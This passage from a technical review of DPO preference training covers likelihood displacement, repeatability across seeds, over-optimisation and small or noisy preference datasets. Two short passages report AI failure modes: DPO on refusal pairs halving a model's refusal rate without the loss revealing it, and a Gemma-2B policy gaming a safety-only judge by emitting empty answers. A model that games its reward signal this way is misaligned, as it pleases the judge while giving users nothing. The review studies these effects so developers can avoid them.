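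The theory also does not settle whether to use a fixed number of labels on many pairs or to label fewer pairs repeatedly. Five labels on each of 100 pairs would show where people disagree and make false unanimity less common, but one label on each of 500 pairs covers more prompts and responses. The overfitting argument is a reason to repeat labels and the connectivity results are a reason to vary the pairs, but no bound shows which matters more for a pretrained network. The bounds all concern how well a model scores or ranks responses, or what reward it earns under a simplified model, so even a tight bound would not guarantee that people prefer the text the trained model writes.

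## Experiments on how DPO behaves during training

Most of the theorems concern where DPO training ends. In experiments, researchers can also follow a whole run by testing the model at intervals, repeating the run with different random seeds, or recording the probabilities of the responses in the dataset. Most of the runs they have examined this way used between 12,000 and 170,000 preference pairs, but some of the clearest evidence about mechanisms comes from training on a single prompt.

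### Win rates during training

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues. At several points during training, GPT-4 compared the model's answers with the responses people had preferred in the dataset. The model's win rate peaked fairly early, then held roughly steady before declining slightly.

This was true at several sampling temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. At 0 it always takes the most probable one, and at 1 it samples according to its probabilities. On Reddit summaries, a DPO version of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J won 61% of comparisons with human-written summaries at temperature 0. Its win rate fell much less than the PPO version's as the temperature rose. At high temperatures, the PPO version could fall to the level of the base GPT-J model.

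Low sensitivity to temperature is only weak evidence of stable training. If a model puts nearly all its probability on one token at each step, raising the temperature to 1 changes its output little, so a model whose outputs had lost much of their variety would also show low sensitivity. The experiments also provide little evidence about repeatability. For the sentiment task, Rafailov and colleagues varied $\beta$ from 0.05 to 5, but they varied the random seed only for a baseline that imitated the preferred responses.

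### Training without the weight

Unlikelihood training, the baseline that filled its Reddit summaries with the word "when", raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the dispreferred one, but never reduces a pair's weight. Rafailov and colleagues multiplied the term that lowers the dispreferred response's probability by a coefficient between 0.05 and 1. They included the method in their sentiment comparison because it worked well enough on short movie reviews, but left it out of their summary and dialogue comparisons because its output there was mostly meaningless.

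The reference model enters DPO's gradient only through the weight, so this baseline lacks both the weight and the reference model, and the comparison can't show which of them prevents the collapse. SimPO, a later method, has no reference model and uses the average log-probability per token, but it keeps the logistic loss, so a pair's weight still shrinks as the gap between its responses grows. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and SimPO in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, and SimPO worked well with several of their datasets. The shrinking weight therefore seems to be enough to prevent this kind of collapse, at least when the method also corrects for length.

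### Repeated runs with different seeds

Melikidze and colleagues measured repeatability by training a version of Llama 3.1 on about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs five times, each with a different random seed, which changed the order of the data among other things. They then ran one seed five times. Those runs differed only because parallel processors round numbers in a varying order.

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) ran DPO with five random seeds. Their model takes a single internal vector from a language model that has just read a short text and generates a reconstruction of that text. For each training text, they sampled eight reconstructions and paired a high-scoring one with a low-scoring one. The automatic score depended on how well another model could answer questions from the reconstruction alone, and on how many names and numbers the reconstruction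 preserved. The table gives gains over the model before DPO, in points out of 100.

| Measure | Gain from DPO | Standard deviation, five seeds | Standard deviation, same seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 5.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Win rate (AlpacaEval 2) | 2.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
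| Average of these four | 3.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Reconstruction: overall meaning | 8.9 | 1.0 | not tested |
| Reconstruction: specific details | 7.0 | 0.9 | not tested |

The average gains are roughly eight to twelve times the spread between seeds, and changing the seed made about as little difference as rounding. Results on individual benchmarks are less reliable. The gain in following instructions was only about twice the spread between runs with the same seed, so a single run can't reliably detect a one-point difference.

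Both studies trained small add-on matrices and kept the original weights frozen, which may make runs more alike than full training would. Neither repeated PPO training, so they show that DPO is repeatable but not that it is more repeatable than reinforcement learning. Melikidze and colleagues did retrain a separate reward model with different seeds. Its average score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, varied by 1.1 points, which is small compared with a typical gain of almost 30 points.

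The choice of preference pairs affected results far more than the seed did. With the same prompts and starting model, average gains ranged from 1.6 to 13.7 points depending on the rule for selecting which two responses to compare. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection itself with five seeds, the standard deviation rose to 0.6. In their main comparison, however, one rule gained 12.0 points, about three standard deviations above its five-seed average of 10.1. Something besides the seed probably differed between the two sets of runs, so the spread between seeds may understate how much results vary in practice.

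Zhao and colleagues also tested whether DPO's gains came simply from training on good examples. Fine-tuning the same model on the preferred reconstructions alone raised its score for overall meaning from 25.4 to 25.7. DPO on the full preference pairs raised it to 33.4, so almost all the benefit came from the contrast with the dispreferred responses.

### Preferred responses that become less likely

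The same contrast can lower the probability of the preferred response, as in the earlier example, where both responses became less likely while the loss improved. In 2024, Pal and colleagues proved that the DPO loss permits this and observed it on common datasets, especially when the two responses in a pair were nearly identical. Other groups reported falling probabilities at about the same time and suggested explanations including limited model capacity, the interaction of many training examples, and the preceding SFT stage.

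Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named the effect likelihood displacement and showed that it can occur without any of these conditions. They asked models to say, in one token, whether they agreed with a statement. After a short SFT stage, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt, with one token preferred to another. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

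| Model | Training preference | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 96% to 27% | Other forms of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 85% to 1% | Another form of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 65% to 44% | Other forms of "No", but also "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 99% to 3% | Other forms of "Yes" |
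| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 98% to 39% | Other forms of "Sure", but also "No" and "Never" |

Displacement is harmless when the probability moves to an equivalent answer, such as "Yes" with a space in front of it, but it is a serious failure when the probability moves to the opposite answer, which happened when the preferred and dispreferred tokens had similar meanings. Razin and colleagues found similar results when they skipped SFT and when they replaced DPO with IPO, so IPO's finite target for the gap doesn't prevent displacement.

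The failure also occurred in a realistic setting. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused many harmful requests, was trained on preference pairs meant to teach refusal. Its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because training had moved probability away from the preferred refusals and towards answers that complied. A developer who monitored only the loss and the margins would not have noticed the problem.

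### Why similar responses cause displacement

A language model turns the text so far into a hidden vector, and it has another vector for every token in its vocabulary. The score of a token is the dot product of its vector with the hidden vector, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. When DPO trains on a pair of single tokens, its effect on the hidden vector changes the score of any token $z$ in proportion to

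$$W_z \cdot (W_{y_w} - W_{y_l})$$

where $W$ denotes a token's vector. If the preferred and dispreferred tokens have similar vectors, most of what they share cancels in the subtraction, and the remainder can point away from the preferred token.

Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, one for agreement and one for emphasis, with "Yes" at (1, 0), "No" at (−1, 0) and "Never" at (−1.5, 0.5). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden vector in the direction of their difference, (0.5, −0.5). A step of that size adds 0.5 to the score of "Yes", subtracts 0.5 from "No" and subtracts 1 from "Never". The DPO loss falls because "No" rises relative to "Never", but "Yes" rises relative to both. If the probabilities of "Yes", "No" and "Never" start at 10%, 85% and 5%, four such steps change them to 86%, 13% and 0.1%.

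Training also changes the token vectors, and this raises the score of the preferred token. Displacement therefore occurs when the effect through the hidden vector is stronger. For responses of many tokens, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the CHES score. It adds up the hidden vectors along each response, giving $H_w$ for the preferred response and $H_l$ for the dispreferred one:

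$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

A higher score indicates a greater risk of displacement. Because the vectors are sums, the score depends on the length of the responses as well as their meaning. If both responses had the same average hidden vector, the score would be positive whenever the dispreferred response was longer.

The derivation treats every hidden vector as separately adjustable, although a real network computes them all from shared weights, so the experimental support is important. On the public datasets UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, the CHES score identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement, while measures based on shared words or other comparisons of hidden vectors did not.

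Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, explain the falling probabilities through the shape of the loss. Differentiating it with respect to the two probabilities gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi(y_l)}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi(y_w)} = -\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)}$$

If the preferred response has a probability of 10% and the dispreferred one 0.1%, the loss is 100 times as sensitive to a change in the dispreferred response's probability as to an equal change in the preferred one's. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO training gradually shifts to suppressing bad responses and loses control over the good ones.

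This ratio depends on measuring changes in probability. In log-probabilities, DPO always pushes the preferred response up as strongly as it pushes the rejected one down, so the ratio alone can't explain why a preferred response becomes less likely. Yan and colleagues also note that the two responses often share words and patterns, so suppressing one can suppress the other. This overlap is the main explanation, and it agrees with Razin and colleagues' analysis.

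Yan and colleagues ran a small simulation in which a three-layer network chose among ten responses to each of four prompts. Eight of the responses appeared in the preference data and began with a probability of 12% each, while the other two shared the remaining 4%. At first, preferred responses gained probability and dispreferred ones lost it. Later in the 500 passes through the data, the preferred responses also began to lose probability, and the unseen responses gained it. Developers make far fewer passes, so the simulation shows how training could proceed but can't be used to predict when the reversal would occur in a language model.

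Yan and colleagues report that training a separate reward model doesn't show this pattern. One likely reason is that a reward model's scores don't have to add up to 1, so lowering the scores of both responses doesn't automatically raise the score of a third. Shifting the scores of all responses to a prompt equally would also do no harm, since only the differences between scores matter. Yan and colleagues attribute much of PPO's advantage over DPO to this difference, although PPO also trains on fresh responses, unlike DPO.

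### Loss terms and data filters

Pal and colleagues' remedy, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty to the DPO loss that applies only when the preferred response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$-\log\sigma\bigg(\text{margin} - \beta\lambda \max\Big(0,\; \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\Big)\bigg)$$

The setting $\lambda$ controls the strength of the penalty. If the preferred response's log-probability falls from −40 to −42 while the margin reaches 1, the penalty with $\lambda = 5$ and $\beta = 0.1$ subtracts 1 from the margin. The loss returns to its starting value of 0.693, so widening the gap in this way does not reduce it. A simpler alternative adds an ordinary SFT loss on the preferred responses.

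Razin and colleagues instead removed the pairs with the highest CHES scores before training. In their refusal experiment, this prevented the loss of refusals more effectively than adding an SFT term did. This makes sense because an SFT term raises the probability of the preferred response but doesn't change the direction in which a very similar pair pushes the probabilities of other responses. But filtering also discards comparisons between similar responses, which may carry the finer distinctions that a developer wants the model to learn.

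Yan and colleagues tried adding an SFT term and weighting the preferred and dispreferred responses differently in the gradient. They describe a trade-off in which stronger corrections reduce displacement but move the method away from learning preferences. Zhao and colleagues' comparison suggests that moving too far could lose much of DPO's benefit, because imitating preferred responses alone achieved very little on their task.

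### Whether the preferred response becomes more likely than the other

A positive margin means that training has raised the odds of the preferred response over the dispreferred one, compared with the reference model. Ranking accuracy, a stricter measure, is the share of pairs for which the trained model gives the preferred response the higher probability.

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), Chen and colleagues measured how often widely used models trained with RLHF or DPO give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Most models scored below 60% on common preference datasets, where random guessing would score 50%. The researchers also calculated what the models would score if they optimised their objectives perfectly, and the real models fell well short of that.

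The reference model explains much of the difficulty. Let $c$ be the amount by which the dispreferred response's log-probability exceeds the preferred one's under the reference model. DPO has to reach a margin of $\beta c$ before the order changes, which means reducing the loss on that pair to

$$\log\big(1 + e^{-\beta c}\big)$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1 and $c$ at 20, the loss must fall from 0.693 to 0.127 before the pair's order changes. With $c$ at 47, it must fall to 0.009, where the pair's weight is less than a fiftieth of its starting value. DPO therefore pushes a badly ordered pair least when the pair is close to changing order. Such gaps appear to be common, since Yang and colleagues (2026) found that 47 was about one standard deviation for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on data based on UltraFeedback.

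A model with low ranking accuracy can still write good answers. A long preferred response can have a lower probability than a short dispreferred one merely because it has more tokens, and the model may generate neither. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rise together while the model remains close to the reference model, but stop doing so as it moves further away.

### Over-optimisation within a single run

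Rafailov and colleagues asked whether a slight decline in their dialogue model's win rate late in training was due to over-optimisation. A 2024 follow-up by Rafailov and a partly different team, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found clear evidence of over-optimisation in DPO and related methods. As models moved further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. The decline often began during the first pass through the dataset.

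DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but its loss can keep improving on the training pairs while the model gets worse at generating new responses. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), DPO tends to overfit because it enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, not during training. When each pair has only one hard label, the constraint can lose its effect even at the optimal solution.

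Stopping after one pass through the data, a common precaution, may therefore be too late. Developers can't tell from the training loss when quality peaks, so they have to save several versions of the model during the run and compare the text each one generates.

### Repeated rounds of DPO

Developers often run DPO in several rounds, each using new responses from the latest model, to address new kinds of mistakes that a fixed dataset can't correct. Usually, the latest model also becomes the next reference model, so the loss measures changes from a new starting point in each round and doesn't limit the total distance from the original model.

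In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B for three rounds on 12,000 examples from Anthropic's helpfulness data. After each round, a reward model compared the policy's new responses to produce the next set of preference pairs. With clean labels, the policy's win rate against the SFT model, as judged by GPT-4.1-nano, rose from 58.2% after one round to 62.0% after two and 63.9% after three. With 10% of the labels flipped at random, it rose from 56.8% to 61.5% and then fell to 59.7%.

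That last fall could be chance, since a win rate near 60% on 1,000 test prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 points, but two other measures make a real decline more likely. On prompts from UltraFeedback, which the model had not trained on, the win rate fell from 57.4% to 51.1% in the third round. The average score from the reward model that had ranked the training responses, before the random label flips, also fell from 0.621 to 0.589. The SFT model scored 0.582, so the model had lost most of its gain on this measure.

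Fu and Xue's remedy is to use a weighted average of the models from all previous rounds as the next reference. The third-round win rate was 68.4% with 10% of labels flipped and 70.8% with clean labels, both higher than with ordinary repeated DPO. This suggests that replacing the reference with the latest model causes part of the problem, though the experiment covers only one small model and three rounds.

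Zhao and colleagues repeated DPO on their reconstruction task for up to six rounds and used separate validation data to select the best round. The scores kept rising, but the writing got worse. They counted an output as repetitive if at least half of its four-token sequences were repeats.

| Model reconstructing the text | Rounds of DPO | Information recovered, out of 100 | Repetitive outputs | Average length in words |
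|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, from Llama-3.1-8B's vectors | 0 | 38.9 | 1.5% | 29 |
| | 1 | 47.2 | 10.8% | 41 |
| | 4 | 62.4 | 36.6% | 48 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, from its own vectors | 0 | 47.3 | 0.3% | 26 |
| | 1 | 52.3 | 30.1% | 39 |
| | 4 | 58.7 | 55.5% | 47 |

The repetition is striking because Zhao and colleagues never used an output that met this definition as a preferred response, though they allowed such outputs as dispreferred responses. Training may have favoured outputs just below the threshold, which could include more correct guesses by restating them, or it may have moved probability to repetitive text that the pairs didn't penalise enough. Zhao and colleagues consider some repetition acceptable because their aim is to recover information, but in a chatbot it would be a serious fault that the automatic score would not have reflected.

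### Which kinds of stability hold up

At ordinary dataset sizes, DPO usually reduces its loss smoothly, and runs with different seeds reach similar average scores. The evidence that DPO tolerates different settings is more mixed. It worked with a wide range of $\beta$ on the sentiment task, but run length and the number of rounds can determine whether the model improves or gets worse.

None of these experiments repeated training on a newly collected set of human comparisons, so they don't show how much the result depends on the particular people and pairs in the sample. Even when training is smooth and repeatable, it can consistently make preferred responses less likely if the two responses in a pair are very similar.

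## Experiments with few or noisy preference pairs

A preference dataset can be small because it has few pairs, few distinct prompts, or few labels per pair. Researchers have mostly varied the number of pairs, sometimes without adding any prompts.

Several experiments train on a few thousand pairs that a program selected from 60,000 or more labelled ones. A developer whose whole dataset is 2,000 labelled pairs can't be as selective, so the results for randomly chosen subsets are the most relevant to them.

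### Hundreds of pairs

In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to continue Shakespeare's sonnets from the first three lines, using as few as 65 preference pairs. After SFT, they ran DPO on pairs in which Shakespeare's continuation was preferred to one of the model's attempts. They scored the results with chrF, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many short character sequences a text shares with the original.

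| Preference pairs | Distinct sonnets | Score after SFT | Best score with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 65 | 41.46 | 41.74 |
| 97 | 97 | 41.75 | 41.94 |
| 325 | 65 | 41.46 | 41.46 |

The gains of 0.28 and 0.19 are too small to be strong evidence of improvement. When Feng and Yang evaluated one SFT model 20 times with different sampling seeds, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.28 and averaged 41.86, almost as high as the best DPO model's score. For the run with 65 pairs, they also held back half of the sonnets from SFT to use in DPO. The resulting score of 41.74 only matches that of SFT alone with all the sonnets.

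The set of 325 pairs contained up to five rejected attempts for each of the same 65 sonnets. The model trained on it scored best before any DPO training, so the extra pairs didn't help. This suggests that the number of distinct prompts matters more than the number of pairs, though Feng and Yang report only one training run per set. The test was also hard for DPO, because the two models that improved had made only about 25 to 35 small updates when they scored best, and chrF measures overlap with Shakespeare's text, not the quality of a different continuation.

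Gupta, Kumar and Sinha (2026), in *BITS Pilani at SemEval-2026 Task 9*, applied DPO to a 12-billion-parameter classifier that reads a social media post, fills in a short checklist, and decides whether the post is politically polarising. They measured macro-F1, the average of the two classes' F1 scores, which fall with both false alarms and misses. After SFT, the model scored 0.810 on 1,452 test posts. DPO on four sets of 170 to 260 older, unfiltered preference pairs lowered this to between 0.799 and 0.802.

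They then built 299 new pairs from posts the SFT model had misclassified, and used another language model to remove doubtful comparisons. With these pairs, six of the nine values of $\beta$ they tried beat SFT, and the scores ranged from 0.807 to 0.816. Gupta and colleagues credit the filtering, which is plausible, although the filtered pairs were also newer and slightly more numerous. Even the best setting classified only seven more posts correctly than SFT, and they chose that setting by its score on the test posts.

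### Thousands of pairs

DPO can work with several thousand pairs. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) ran DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model that had gone through SFT but no preference training. For each of four datasets, they used all the pairs, a random tenth, or a tenth chosen by how hard the pairs seemed. Before DPO, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 2.6%.

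| Dataset | Pairs in one tenth | Random tenth | Hardest tenth | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (Reddit votes) | 38,500 | 16.6% | 17.9% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 7,700 | 19.6% | 20.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 6,100 | 17.5% | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 10,000 | 18.6% | 19.9% | 18.7% |

Training on a random tenth of the pairs produced at least 92% of the gain from the whole dataset every time, and on Skywork it did better than the whole dataset. Which pairs were used mattered much less than whether DPO was done at all. The hardest tenth beat the random tenth by about 1 point. That is roughly the sampling error on a benchmark with 805 prompts, but the hardest tenth did better on all four datasets.

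Other models gained much less from a similar number of pairs. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Llama-3-8B on 6,000 random pairs from UltraFeedback. The version they had fine-tuned themselves with SFT rose from 9.6% to 12.3% on the same benchmark. Meta's own Instruct version, which started much higher, stayed at about 23%, but it rose to 31.5% when trained on 6,000 random pairs of its own responses. The gain from a few thousand pairs can therefore range from nothing to 17 points, depending on the starting model, the training settings, and the source of the responses.

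Adding pairs from the same prompts has little effect. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey several constraints at once, such as a word limit and a required tone. The original model met every constraint in 55.9% of its answers. DPO raised this to 66.7% with 5,000 pairs, 67.6% with 15,000 and 66.8% with 20,000. Huang and colleagues got the extra pairs by sampling more responses instead of writing more instructions, so the result is similar to the one with the sonnets. It doesn't rule out a benefit from adding 15,000 pairs from new prompts.

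### Choosing pairs with large or small margins

Deng and colleagues look for pairs in which the preferred response is clearly better. They argue that wrong labels make preferences look weaker than they are: if errors flip 10% of the labels, a true reward difference of 2 looks like only 1.4. Pairs with a large estimated margin are less likely to have a wrong label, and their estimated margins tend to be larger than the true difference, which offsets the effect of wrong labels. They acknowledge that this can overcorrect, so training on such pairs needs early stopping or some other restraint.

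Their method, BeeS, estimates each pair's margin in two ways. One estimate comes from an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters. For the other, they run DPO on a small model with 2,000 random pairs and use its implicit rewards. They rescale both margins to lie between 0 and 1, giving $p_1$ and $p_2$, and combine them as if they were independent evidence that the label is right:

$$\frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

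Two estimates of 0.9 combine to 0.99, while 0.9 and 0.2 combine to 0.69, so a pair ranks near the top only if both estimates are high. This matters because the two estimates were only weakly correlated on UltraFeedback.

Deng and colleagues compared selection rules by training a 3-billion-parameter model on 2,000 pairs from each of three datasets. The table gives win rates as judged by GPT-4.

| Training pairs | Reddit summaries | Helpful and Harmless | UltraFeedback |
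|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 at random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| 2,000 with the largest reward-model margins | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| 2,000 with the largest implicit margins | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| 2,000 chosen by BeeS | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| All pairs | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

BeeS was the only rule that did well on all three. Some of the benefit of using less data may have come from stopping sooner. Every run made two passes with the same learning rate, so training on all pairs involved roughly 20 to 50 times as many updates. Random subsets also beat the full set on Reddit summaries and, by a small margin, on UltraFeedback. But in the tests with 6,000 pairs, where the full dataset beat a random subset every time, BeeS still beat the full dataset by 1.4 to 4.1 points.

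In a further test, Deng and colleagues lowered $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 and found that training on 3,000 selected pairs worked about as well as training on all 60,000. A smaller $\beta$ lets each pair influence training for longer, but it also lets a few labels move the policy much further, which is risky if any of them are wrong.

Qi and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite, which is to keep the pairs with the smallest implicit reward gap. They compute the gap with a Llama 3 model that has already had preference training. They reason that DPO gives more weight to pairs with small gaps, so these pairs should teach the model more. But the weight depends on the gap under the model being trained, and that gap is zero for every pair at the start. The argument can hold only later in training, and only if the same pairs have small gaps under both models.

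Under Qi and colleagues' rule, a gap of −3 is also smaller than a gap of 0, so the rule first selects pairs that the selecting model ranks opposite to their labels. Deng and colleagues found such pairs harmful. Training on the 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs with the most negative implicit margins gave a win rate of 37%, compared with 83% for random pairs. Yet on the same dataset, Qi and colleagues' subset did slightly better than a random one.

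The two experiments used different models to select pairs, and Deng and colleagues took the lowest 3% while Qi and colleagues took the lowest 10%. The very lowest pairs may be mostly mislabelled, and those just above them may be merely difficult. One result from Qi and colleagues fits this explanation. A reward model trained on the lowest 5% of SHP reached 63% accuracy on a standard test, but one trained on the lowest 10% reached 71%, about the same as with all the data. However, they don't report a similar comparison for DPO, and the lower accuracy at 5% could also be due to having less data, so the contradiction remains unresolved.

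Both methods need more data than the size of the final subset suggests, because they start from a fully labelled dataset and rely on models trained on many other comparisons. They can save computing time when labels are plentiful, but they don't show that 2,000 labels are enough.

### Whether selection beats random choice

Selecting pairs before labelling them could reduce the number of labels needed. *RANDOM IS HARD TO BEAT* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with online DPO, using another model to judge pairs of the current policy's responses. It compared random selection with an active method that picks the prompts on which the policy is most uncertain, then takes the pairs from these with the largest difference in implicit reward. Each run had a budget of 10,000 pairs and was repeated with three seeds.

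The harmlessness experiments combined three small policies with four judges. Active selection had the higher average win rate in six of the twelve combinations, and random choice did in the other six. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, random choice won for all three policies, in one case by 85% to 66%. Active selection also took about 20 times as long per round. However, some of the random runs collapsed into useless output, which the active runs mostly avoided.

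Melikidze and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. In their system, up to 30 language models respond to each prompt, and a reward model estimates the quality of each response and the uncertainty of that estimate. They introduce two rules for choosing pairs of responses with large differences in quality. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible difference, given the uncertainty. DRTS draws two random sets of scores from the range of plausible values, then pairs the highest-scoring response in one set with the lowest-scoring in the other. The resulting datasets matched or beat those from simpler rules with as little as one sixth of the labels.

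The disagreement most likely comes from the range of responses available. Thirty models of very different sizes write both excellent and terrible answers, so the choice of which two to compare matters a lot. Responses from a single policy are much more alike, so the choice matters less. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, on models with up to 7 billion parameters, so a better method might still help. Still, random selection is a sensible default for a developer who samples responses from one model, and checking the output for collapse is probably a better use of time than elaborate selection.

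### Repeated passes through the same pairs

A developer with few pairs may want to train on them several times. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) tried this in *ZEPHYR* with about 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs, starting from the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral. After one pass, the model had a positive margin on every training pair, which they took as a sign of strong overfitting, but the best model came from three passes. GPT-4 judges the answers in both of their chat benchmarks. MT-Bench scores answers from 1 to 10, and AlpacaEval measures a win rate against an older OpenAI model.

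| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then one pass of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| SFT, then three passes of DPO | 7.34 | 90.6% |

A model can still change a lot after it reaches perfect training accuracy. A pair with a margin of 0.1 already counts as correct but keeps 95% of its original gradient weight, so later passes continue to raise the margin. Because the model uses the same parameters for all prompts, these updates also strengthen behaviors that apply to new prompts, such as answering fully or getting the format right.

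A model can also become overconfident about labels without writing worse answers. It may badly underestimate how often people disagree and still identify the more popular response. The overfitting that theory predicts for single labels is mostly this kind of overconfidence, which makes answers worse only when it moves the policy too far or in the wrong direction.

The benchmarks may also have overstated the benefit of the longer run. GPT-4 supplied the labels for UltraFeedback and then judged the results, so a model that kept learning GPT-4's preferences would keep scoring higher, though human raters might have preferred an earlier version. Tunstall and colleagues note that GPT-4 is biased towards long answers and towards models trained on its output.

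Longer training made models worse in some cases. When Tunstall and colleagues gave the model more than one pass of SFT, extra passes of DPO hurt its performance. The effect was far larger in Gupta and colleagues' experiment with 260 pairs, where macro-F1 was 0.80 after two passes and 0.65 after ten. Those ten passes took only about 330 updates, compared with about 6,000 for Zephyr. The learning rates and models differed, so repetition may not be the only cause, but a number of passes that works for 64,000 pairs can't be carried over to a few hundred.

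Zephyr's success also depended on the SFT stage before DPO, which used about 200,000 dialogues. When Tunstall and colleagues skipped that stage and ran one pass of DPO directly on Mistral, the AlpacaEval win rate was only 31%, partly because the model never learned the chat format. A small preference dataset can refine a model that already answers questions, but it can't replace SFT.

### Wrong labels

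Errors in preference data can be random or can favour one kind of response. Random errors seem to do limited damage when they are rare. In the first round of Fu and Xue's repeated-DPO experiment, flipping 10% of the labels made no clear difference to the win rate. This is roughly what theory predicts, since their 12,000 pairs with 10% random errors should be as useful as about 7,700 clean ones. At the same error rate, a developer's 300 pairs would be as useful as about 190 clean ones.

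Models perform much worse when most of their training labels are wrong. Deng and colleagues selected the 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs whose labels most strongly contradicted a reward model's scores. A model trained on these pairs had a win rate of 26%, compared with 83% for one trained on random pairs. On the Helpful and Harmless data the drop was much smaller, from 84% to 70%, probably because the reward model was less reliable there and many of the selected pairs had correct labels.

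The training loss fell about as quickly on the pairs with the most negative margins as on those with the most positive ones, because a model can learn a reversed preference as easily as a correct one. The loss was higher only on pairs with margins near zero, where the preference was unclear. A developer therefore can't use the loss to find wrong labels, and has to read some of the pairs or compare their labels with a separate judge's.

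More data doesn't average out systematic errors. For a smaller version of their classifier, Gupta and colleagues ranked false alarms above misses because they thought missing a polarising post was worse. Training on 330 pairs reduced misses from 158 to 132 and raised false alarms from 137 to 155, a slight improvement overall. Training on the full pool of 721 pairs, from which they had filtered the 330, resulted in 64 misses and 274 false alarms, and macro-F1 fell below its level before DPO. The larger set shifted the errors further toward false alarms, although it also contained duplicates and other poor pairs.

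Labels that favour long answers should have the same effect. In one test by Deng and colleagues, a reward model labelled the policy's own answers over three rounds, and the average response length rose by 83% between the first round and the third. Quality probably improved too, since the length-adjusted win rate also went up. To separate the effect of length bias from the improvement in quality, an experimenter would have to flip labels in favour of the longer response at several known rates, which none of these studies did.

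The most extreme failures occurred when a weak or narrow judge labelled the policy's new responses during training. Oh and colleagues used a reward model specialised in safety as the judge when training Gemma-2B, a small model from Google. In one run, 15 of 16 sampled responses were empty after 300 steps, and all were empty by step 500. The model's win rate according to the judge was above 70%, because empty answers are harmless and the judge kept preferring them.

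In that setting, results varied widely with the random seed. With a different weak judge and random selection, the win rates of Llama-3.2-3B had a standard deviation of 39 points across three seeds. In Melikidze and colleagues' runs on a fixed dataset of 60,000 pairs, the standard deviation was less than 1 point. Both experiments used the same loss, so DPO's repeatability depends heavily on where its labels come from.

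### Better pairs instead of more pairs

Improving the preferred responses can help more than adding pairs. In Huang and colleagues' data, the preferred response was the one that obeyed more constraints in total, but it often broke a constraint that the other response obeyed. Only 63% of their attempts to build a pair gave a preferred response that was at least as good as the other on every constraint. Training on the remaining pairs with plain DPO partly teaches the model to ignore instructions.

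They solve this by changing the instruction. If the preferred response is too long for a limit of 200 words, they rewrite the limit as "at least 200 words", which makes the response correct. They also require a larger margin when the two responses differ on more constraints. With 5,000 pairs, these two changes raised the share of answers that met every constraint from 66.7% to 70.9%, whereas four times as many ordinary pairs had made no difference. The larger margin may account for some of the gain.

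Pairs with clearer differences also helped. Huang and colleagues trained separate models on 5,000 pairs whose responses differed on at least three constraints, on two, or on only one. The models satisfied 83.2%, 82.9% and 80.9% of individual constraints, respectively. An AI model did the labelling, and a single mistake can reverse a pair that differs on one constraint but not a pair that differs on three.

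However, the preferred response doesn't have to be excellent. Melikidze and colleagues built on the delta learning hypothesis, an earlier proposal that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than the quality of either response. One way to apply it without labels is to treat a large model's response as the preferred one and a response from a very small model of the same family as the rejected one. They found that this works well for DPO but not for training reward models.

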